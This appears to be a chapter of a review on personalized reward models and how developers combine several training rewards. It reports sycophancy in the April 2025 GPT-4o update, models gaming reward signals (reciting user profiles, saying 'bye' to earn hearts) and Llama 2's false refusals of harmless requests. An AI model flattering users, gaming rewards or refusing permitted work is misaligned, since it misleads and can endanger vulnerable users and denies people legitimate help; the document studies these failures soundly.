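A personalization score also needs checking against people, because it can rise without users liking the answers better. Two recent studies seem to disagree about how useful a scorer's accuracy is in practice. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Personalized RewardBench* that accuracy on their benchmark is a good guide to how a scorer will steer a policy. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that developers can't use accuracy to choose a scorer.

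### Answer pairs built from users' own criteria

Personalized RewardBench has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes from a different user and has about five criteria for what that user wants from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to every question, each from a different prompt. Both prompts included the user's past posts and the criteria, but one presented the criteria as things the user expects and the other as things to avoid.

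Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected answers also scored about 0.3 to 0.4 lower for factuality and 0.4 to 0.7 lower for helpfulness, although Ma, Gao and colleagues say that the two differ only in personal fit. In their example, a bored PhD student asks whether to tell their supervisor. The preferred answer recommends an open conversation, while the rejected one suggests changing the focus of the research without answering the question. Almost anyone who asked that question would prefer the first answer.

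When the scorers had no information about the user, the highest accuracy was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on the lifestyle questions. It got 72.36% on the arts and 75.51% on society. These figures show how accurate a scorer can be using only general good judgement. When Gemini also had the user's criteria, it picked the right answer at least 97.8% of the time. Giving general scorers the user's past posts made them less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn the posts into a list of likely criteria made up for this loss, and was often more accurate than using no posts.

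Ma, Gao and colleagues tested whether accuracy matters in practice, using six general, non-personalized reward models. They used each one to pick the best of 16 answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and then to train the same policy with PPO. A larger language model graded the results against the users' criteria. The Spearman correlation between the reward models' ranking on the benchmark and their ranking by these grades was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

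Those correlations are higher than those of the two rival benchmarks, which were at most 0.14, but they are weak evidence because there were only six scorers. A random ordering of six would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model had the highest accuracy on the benchmark and came first in both practical tests, but the 1.8-billion-parameter version had the lowest accuracy and came second in both.

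### Ranking, steering and writing

Rezk and colleagues tested personal scorers, including PReF and LoRe, which describe a user as a mixture of shared tastes. Training a separate policy for every user would cost too much, so they used reward-guided decoding. For each next token, the system takes the policy's most probable candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

log(probability under the policy) + λ × reward

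where λ sets how strongly the scorer steers. Suppose the policy gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, the scorer gives them 0.1 and 1.0, and λ is 1. The totals are −0.41 and −0.20, so the less probable word wins.

Ranking accuracy, the first of three measures of success, is the share of a user's held-out choices in which the scorer gives the preferred text the higher score. The second, policy accuracy, uses the same pairs but adds up the formula above over every token to measure how the steered policy ranks the two texts. It can be lower than ranking accuracy because the policy's own probabilities also affect the ranking, and because the scorer has to score unfinished text. The third measure is how closely newly generated text resembles what the user wrote.

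The first two measures were only loosely related. On a dataset of summaries with two opposing styles, Kendall's tau between them was 0.31 with the smallest policy and 0.08 to 0.09 with the larger ones. Tau compares the methods two at a time, so 0.31 means the measures agreed on the order of about 66% of pairs, and 0.08 means about 54%, where chance gives 50%. LoRe did well on both, with 82.6% for ranking and about 81% for policy accuracy, compared with 62% to 65% for the policy without any scorer.

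In a test on PRISM preferences with one pair from each of 139 new users, a non-personal scorer ranked 77.9% of pairs correctly, more than any personal scorer. PReF came closest, with 74.3%. On the full test set, the lead shrank to 1.8 percentage points (64.5% against 62.7%), so the personal scorers brought no benefit but were not much worse.

Rezk and colleagues used only the real PRISM choices, whereas PReF's designers filled the gaps with simulated ones. Rezk and colleagues modified PReF to score one answer at a time. This is a harder test, but its data is closer to what a developer would have. They also report that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its published PRISM results, because of problems in how its developers prepared the data.

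### Examples in context against learned rewards

For the third measure, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The policy writes a title for each abstract, and ROUGE-1 scores the title's word overlap with the real one from 0 to 100. They compared steering by a scorer with prompting the policy with eight of the researcher's past preferences, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract.

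| Policy size | No personalization | Non-personal scorer | Best personal scorer | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

The two smaller policies made little use of the examples. At 7 billion parameters, using the examples scored about 3 points higher than using the best personal scorer. The personal scorers never did noticeably better than the non-personal one.

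Ranking accuracy did not predict these results. With the largest policy, LoRe and the non-personal scorer produced titles with almost identical ROUGE-1 scores (45.97 and 45.96), although their ranking accuracies were 65.6% and 85.0%. This is partly because the rejected title in each pair comes from a different paper with a similar abstract, so a scorer can often choose correctly by checking which title fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. The near-identical scores also suggest that steering changed very few words. If so, the experiment is better evidence about this way of using a scorer than about the scorers themselves.

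The experiment also shows a flaw in the common practice in earlier work of evaluating text with the same scorer used to steer it. With the non-personal scorer, 99.9% of the titles improved on that scorer's own scores, but ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.5 points with the largest policy.

The gain from examples may not come entirely from personalization either, because eight real titles show a model what academic titles look like as well as how one researcher writes them. Rezk and colleagues did not test examples from a different researcher, which would have separated the two effects.

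### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The conclusions differ more than the numbers do. The Spearman correlations in *Personalized RewardBench* are 0.26 and 0.37, and those that Rezk and colleagues found between ranking and policy accuracy run from 0.09 to 0.43. Both sets are weak. The studies also tested different things:

| | Ma, Gao and colleagues | Rezk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering personal questions | Summaries, conversations and paper titles |
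| Scorers put to use | Six general ones, with 1 to 20 billion parameters | Personal and general ones, with at most 0.5 billion parameters |
| Use of the score | Choosing among 16 finished answers; PPO | Choosing each next token |
| Measure of success | A language model's grade on the user's criteria | Ranking by the steered policy; likeness to the user's text |

A scorer trained only on complete answers may work well for choosing among finished answers but badly for choosing the next word. Larger scorers might detect preferences that smaller ones miss, though on *Personalized RewardBench* the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version.

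A later paper by the same lead author narrows the gap between the studies. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared ways of choosing among 64 answers that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote to each request, with information about the user in the prompt. Choosing the answer closest to a reference text gives the largest possible gain. Across nine datasets, the best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of that gain.

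Three of the nine datasets reuse questions from *Personalized RewardBench*, with its preferred answers as the references. On these, the best general scorer's choice among 64 answers was no closer to the reference than a single random answer, although two of the four scorers had ranked between 66% and 75% of the benchmark's pairs correctly. Telling an answer that follows the user's criteria from one written to avoid them is much easier than finding the best of 64 reasonable attempts. The result also depends on the measure, since the same two scorers improved answers in the earlier best-of-16 test, where a judge graded the answers on the criteria.

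The maximum gain is also partly due to chance, because one of the 64 answers will happen to share extra words with the reference, and no scorer could predict which one.

### What word overlap misses

ROUGE measures personal fit too narrowly to replace a scorer that a developer distrusts. Suppose a researcher's own title is "Bone healing in distance runners". A generated title, "How runners recover from stress fractures", shares one word with it and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 18. "Bone healing in elderly patients" shares three words and gets 60, although it describes the wrong people.

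Paper titles are also a narrow test, because the paper's subject determines many of the words and a title has little room to vary in humour, tone or level of detail. Resembling the user's own writing is a sensible goal for a message in the user's name, but the best explanation of how a fracture heals may be one the user couldn't have written.

Asking people avoids these problems, but it matters who they are.

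### Ratings from people who are not the user

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked three paid raters to compare personalized answers with generic ones. The user profiles came from real chatbot conversations, and the requests came from a separate collection. The raters first chose which facts about the user were relevant to each request. Five language models then wrote one answer with those facts and one without. For 80 pairs of answers, the raters considered each relevant fact in turn and rated their preference from 1 (strongly the generic answer) to 5 (strongly the personalized one).

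People judged the personalized answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. That figure includes ties, and the average rating was 3.18, slightly above neutral, so this is evidence of a small benefit rather than harm. The five language models rated the same answers higher, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02.

Several open-weight language models used as judges gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with the user's interest in machine learning. Such mentions made almost no difference to the human raters' scores. A policy trained on one of those judges would be rewarded for reciting the user's profile, which the policy in Zhu and colleagues' experiment learned to do.

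Zhang, Liu and August also trained reward models on the human ratings, and these reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with them. The best language-model judge reached 0.38. The raters' agreement with one another was only moderate too, with a correlation of 0.33, but that doesn't fully explain the scorers' poor results. If the differences between raters were random noise, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of

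3 × 0.325 / (1 + 2 × 0.325) ≈ 0.59

and a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of about √0.59, or 0.77. The learned scorers are far below that. They had very little to learn from, however, with ratings for only 367 combinations of answer and fact.

The disagreement may reflect real differences in preference rather than noise. One rater may dislike being reminded of a hobby while another may find it friendly, and the user could agree with either.

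### Can an outsider judge personal fit?

People can recognize when a response misuses a fact about a stranger, at least when the mistake is deliberate and the dialogue is artificial. *PersEvalBench* (2026) has 403 scenarios in which a response either uses a user's history properly or makes one deliberate mistake, such as ignoring something relevant. People judged these substantially better than five language models did, even when the models had the full history. When a response used too little of the history, the models often detected a fault but classified it as using too much.

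A rater can't check whether the user would like the answer. If the runner's profile says she likes dry humour, a rater can check that a message contains some, but not whether she would find it funny. The raters of Google's film pitches faced the same limit. Zhang, Liu and August write that the user should ideally be the judge.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that infers a user's profile from papers the user selects, proposes ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 users of such tools judged the profiles, proposals and reports it made for them. They found 73% of the results satisfactory but pointed out nine kinds of error that the team's automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated what the user knew.

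The team then had language models predict the users' ratings, but the models never did better than a rule that always predicts the most common rating. Few researchers run this kind of check. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 personalization papers from a major 2025 conference included studies with the system's intended users.

### The case for personal scorers

The best evidence for a personal scorer is Shenfeld and colleagues' trial of PReF, because the participants judged answers made for them. For each of 30 requests, 28 volunteers chose which of two answers they preferred. PReF learned from each volunteer's first 15 choices. The last 15 were the test, in which volunteers chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of it revised to suit them. They did not know when the test began. They preferred the personalized answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4%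 to 76.6%).

The result is encouraging because PReF had learned its base rewards from simulated users and needed only 15 choices to adapt them to a real user. But the volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT, and they judged answers to the team's questions. Some preferred the personalized answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base rewards covered too few kinds of taste to suit everyone.

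The trial also lacks a control that would show how much of the gain came from personalization. For each test question, GPT-4o revised its answer in many styles, and PReF picked the revision with the highest score for that volunteer. A general scorer, or PReF with another volunteer's weights, might also have picked a revision that beat the original answer.

LoRe's result on summaries supports the same side. Its steered policy ranked about 81% of new users' choices correctly when their tastes were clear and opposed. A scorer also needs only clicks from users, which helps when they have no past writing to show a model or can't describe what they like. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with instructions that PRISM participants had written for a chatbot. The written instructions won 61.9% of comparisons with ordinary answers, while PReF won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. But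 language models playing the participants made both the choices and the final judgements, so this shows that PReF can learn a simulated user's taste better than the instructions convey it.

### The case for context alone

A developer who puts examples in the prompt doesn't have to train a scorer, fit weights for each user or choose a steering strength, and there is no score for a policy to exploit. In Rezk and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of examples appeared at 3 billion parameters and grew at 7 billion, and larger policies kept improving as the number of examples increased. The experiment did not include commercial assistants, which are much larger, but the advantage may well hold for them.

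Ma, Zhang and Zhao provide further support. On three datasets of explanations for recommendations, they compared a small ranker that has no weights for individual users with six methods that adapt a scorer or judge to each user, including PReF and LoRe. The ranker did better than PReF and LoRe on all three datasets. Only GPO beat it consistently, by a small margin. Giving each trained scorer another user's weights or examples barely changed the quality of its choices, including GPO's. They explain that the prompt already contained the user's profile, so all the candidate answers were personalized before scoring.

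The ranker still did better than choosing at random among those candidates. So a scorer that isn't adapted to the user can be useful even when the prompt has already personalized the answers. A personal scorer would be worth the extra effort only if it added something that neither the prompt nor a general scorer provides.

Context can lead to factual errors and disclosures, and models tend to use too much of it. In Zhang, Liu and August's study, people marked about 20% of a user's attributes as relevant to a request, while language models marked 40% to 60%.

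None of these studies had the same users compare both approaches. In a direct test, a model would answer each participant's own questions with that participant's examples in the prompt. The participant would then compare three answers, one chosen by a general scorer, one by a scorer fitted to the participant, and one by the same scorer with a stranger's weights. If participants did not prefer the second to the third, the personal weights would be adding nothing.

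## Developers' accounts of models trained on several rewards

Companies that run popular chatbots can collect users' reactions to answers they requested themselves, which these studies had little of. Some companies turn those reactions into a training reward alongside other scores, and a few have published accounts of the results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

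OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once. When choosing them, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. In its early assessment, the company said that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the shift larger, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The new model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes an exchange in which ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped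 taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

Changes that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful result. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.25 points towards flattery. After any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.35 points, but after all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.15. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal.

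Memory may have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases in which it made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a general effect.

### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of requests, gave generally good results, but no pre-launch check specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

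The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Thumbs ratings were therefore used both to reward the model and to judge its success, so a bias towards agreeable answers would have improved both its reward and its test results.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

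The Decoder, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the favoured version too sycophantic, and that management approved it because users returned more often. OpenAI, by contrast, says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The newspaper's version deserves some weight because its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In both accounts, good user metrics outweighed the testers' doubts.

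The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early. It also said it would treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

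### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI did not publish the weights of the rewards, the old and new models' scores on each reward, or any ablations. Without an ablation, an experiment that retrains the model with one change removed, outsiders can't tell whether the thumbs reward would have caused the problem by itself, or whether the problem would have appeared without it. The A/B test doesn't help, because it compared whole models rather than individual changes. Testing every combination of the three named changes would take eight versions of the model.

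Georgetown Law's brief interprets the episode as OpenAI giving more weight to user satisfaction. That may be right, but adding a new reward can reduce the primary reward's influence even if every existing weight stays the same. The brief also noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification.

The company has an interest in presenting the failure as an oversight, but its admission that it launched the update despite testers' doubts is credible because it is embarrassing. Its explanation of the cause is plausible, though outsiders cannot check it.

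OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a later fix, in which OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward in training GPT-5. On fixed requests, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the faster GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The results from real conversations are encouraging, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

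### Published weights from Meta

Meta has published an experiment that includes much of the information OpenAI left out. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on three learned scores: helpfulness, safety, and the probability that a user would react to the answer with a heart emoji. The heart score measures appeal to users in general, not to a particular user. They produced three models by keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varying only the weight on the heart score. Meta then randomly assigned users of its chatbot to one of the three models.

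| Weight on heart score | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one in the scorer's training data. The policy exploited this pattern, and when a user typed gibberish, the model with the highest heart weight repeatedly said goodbye. Both models trained on the heart score also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

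Each scorer had its own set of training requests, so the helpfulness scorer wasn't grading the answers that earned the heart reward. Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high. Liu and colleagues used this kind of conditional reward for length.

This is much stronger evidence about a reward's effects than OpenAI's account, because the three models had otherwise identical training. It shows that a small weight on user reactions can change a model's manner, and that a larger weight reduces helpfulness, at least as the helpfulness scorer measures it.

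*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers relied mainly on a scorer trained on annotators' preferences. They also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but they found data on user behaviour noisy and in the end used these predictions only to select training examples.

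Their twelfth version shows how a developer can notice overoptimization. Its win rate against the previous version, as judged by the reward model, was 70.7% on requests from real users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% on requests from internal testers. In a week-long A/B test, people who used the product then used it 2.9% less. The team now treats a gap between the two win rates as a warning and keeps the win rate below 65%. The next three versions did better, but one failure and three successes are weak evidence for that exact limit.

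Success here meant engagement, or how regularly and how much people used the product. By this standard, a flattering model that brought people back would count as an improvement, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o reportedly did at OpenAI.

### A reward for one personality

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, that a single default personality can't capture every preference of 500 million weekly users. It planned to let users choose from several personalities. Nerdy, one of the personalities it later offered, had its own training reward for a playful, nerdy style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a strange habit to that reward.

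After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit was obvious by GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

That concentration doesn't prove that the reward was responsible, because the Nerdy instructions also asked for playful language. The training data provides better evidence. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the two words, and in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score those with the words higher.

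OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. If mentions tripled in Nerdy answers, for example, they also roughly tripled elsewhere, from a much lower level. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning doesn't confine a habit to the setting where it was rewarded. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later supervised training, which can spread the habit further. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised training examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

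OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed its reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures. The account includes no model trained without the Nerdy reward, so the reward's role in the spread is a well-supported inference, not an experimental result. Mentions of goblins are also easy to count, whereas a developer would have much more trouble noticing if a personality reward made answers to other users slightly less accurate.

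Rewards can spread useful behaviour in the same way. OpenAI also reports that mixing a small amount of training on good traits into a broader run made a model more truthful, more open to correction, and better on dozens of other evaluations, including tests for reward hacking.

### Llama 2's switching rule

Developers have been more open about how they combine helpfulness with safety. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained a separate reward model for each, because it is hard for a single model to score both well when the most helpful answer is also the most dangerous. When annotators had judged one answer in a pair significantly safer, the safety model picked that answer 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%. When they had judged one answer significantly more helpful, the safety model picked it 64.6% of the time and the helpfulness model 80.7%.

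Meta's reward for an answer used only one of the two scores:

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the request as risky or the safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

Training then rescaled the chosen score and subtracted a KL penalty.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers (a recall of 0.55). The tags were therefore important, because an unsafe answer to an untagged request received its full helpfulness score if its safety score was above 0.15.

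The opposite problem is refusing harmless requests. Meta fine-tuned six versions of the model with increasing amounts of safety data and the same helpfulness data. The average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same, but false refusals became more common. They remained rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05% with all the safety data, but were much more common on 210 requests that only sounded dangerous, such as asking for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. The experiment varied the data and not the switching rule, so it can't show how much the rule contributed.

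### Safe-completions

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It grades the answer instead of the request:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0, which makes the whole reward 0, and a minor violation gets a score in between. An answer can earn the helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. Before this stage, the model learns from supervised examples to choose between a full answer, a general one without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives.

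Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, with GPT-5. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal activity:

| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe-completions | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
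| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The team measured refusals indirectly, using an automatic helpfulness grade from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal gets 1. In the controlled comparison, on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, the new training raised the average grade of safe answers to malicious requests by more than one point, so bare refusals probably became much rarer.

Unsafe answers also became less harmful. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In one setback, the new model in the controlled pair gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity.

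The controlled comparison of the two models is better evidence than developers' reports usually provide, and the reviewers used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. But the models differed in both their supervised examples and their reward, so the comparison supports the method as a whole and doesn't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them.

### One borderline request under both rules

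Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The user could be preparing a fireworks display or something worse. Suppose a model writes three answers, and that both rules use the same invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Llama 2 rule, tagged request | Llama 2 rule, untagged request | Safe-completions |
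|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refusal with safety standards and a checklist for suppliers | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.60** | **0.57** |

If the request has a tag, Llama 2's rule doesn't count helpfulness, and the bare refusal scores slightly higher than the checklist. In practice, the safety scorer might have rated the checklist higher, because a tenth of its training data came from helpfulness comparisons. Without the tag, the checklist scores higher under both rules.

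Llama 2's rule and multiplication respond very differently to a scorer's mistake. If the safety scorer gave the full instructions 0.20 instead of 0.10 on an untagged request, Llama 2's rule would give them a reward of 0.95, and they would rank first. Multiplication would give them only 0.19, and they would beat the checklist only if their safety score exceeded 0.60.

The released models behaved similarly. o3 gave full specifications when the request sounded technical but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist. OpenAI chose to publish this single example, though it is consistent with the larger comparison.

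About a tenth of OpenAI's test requests fell into the "sensitive information" category, and only some of those concerned privacy. The privacy rule that Yuan and colleagues describe bars a model from helping to find or disclose other people's private data. It doesn't clearly cover the office party message, which reveals the user's own diagnosis. Multiplying the rewards would remove the message's reward only if the safety scorer detected the disclosure.
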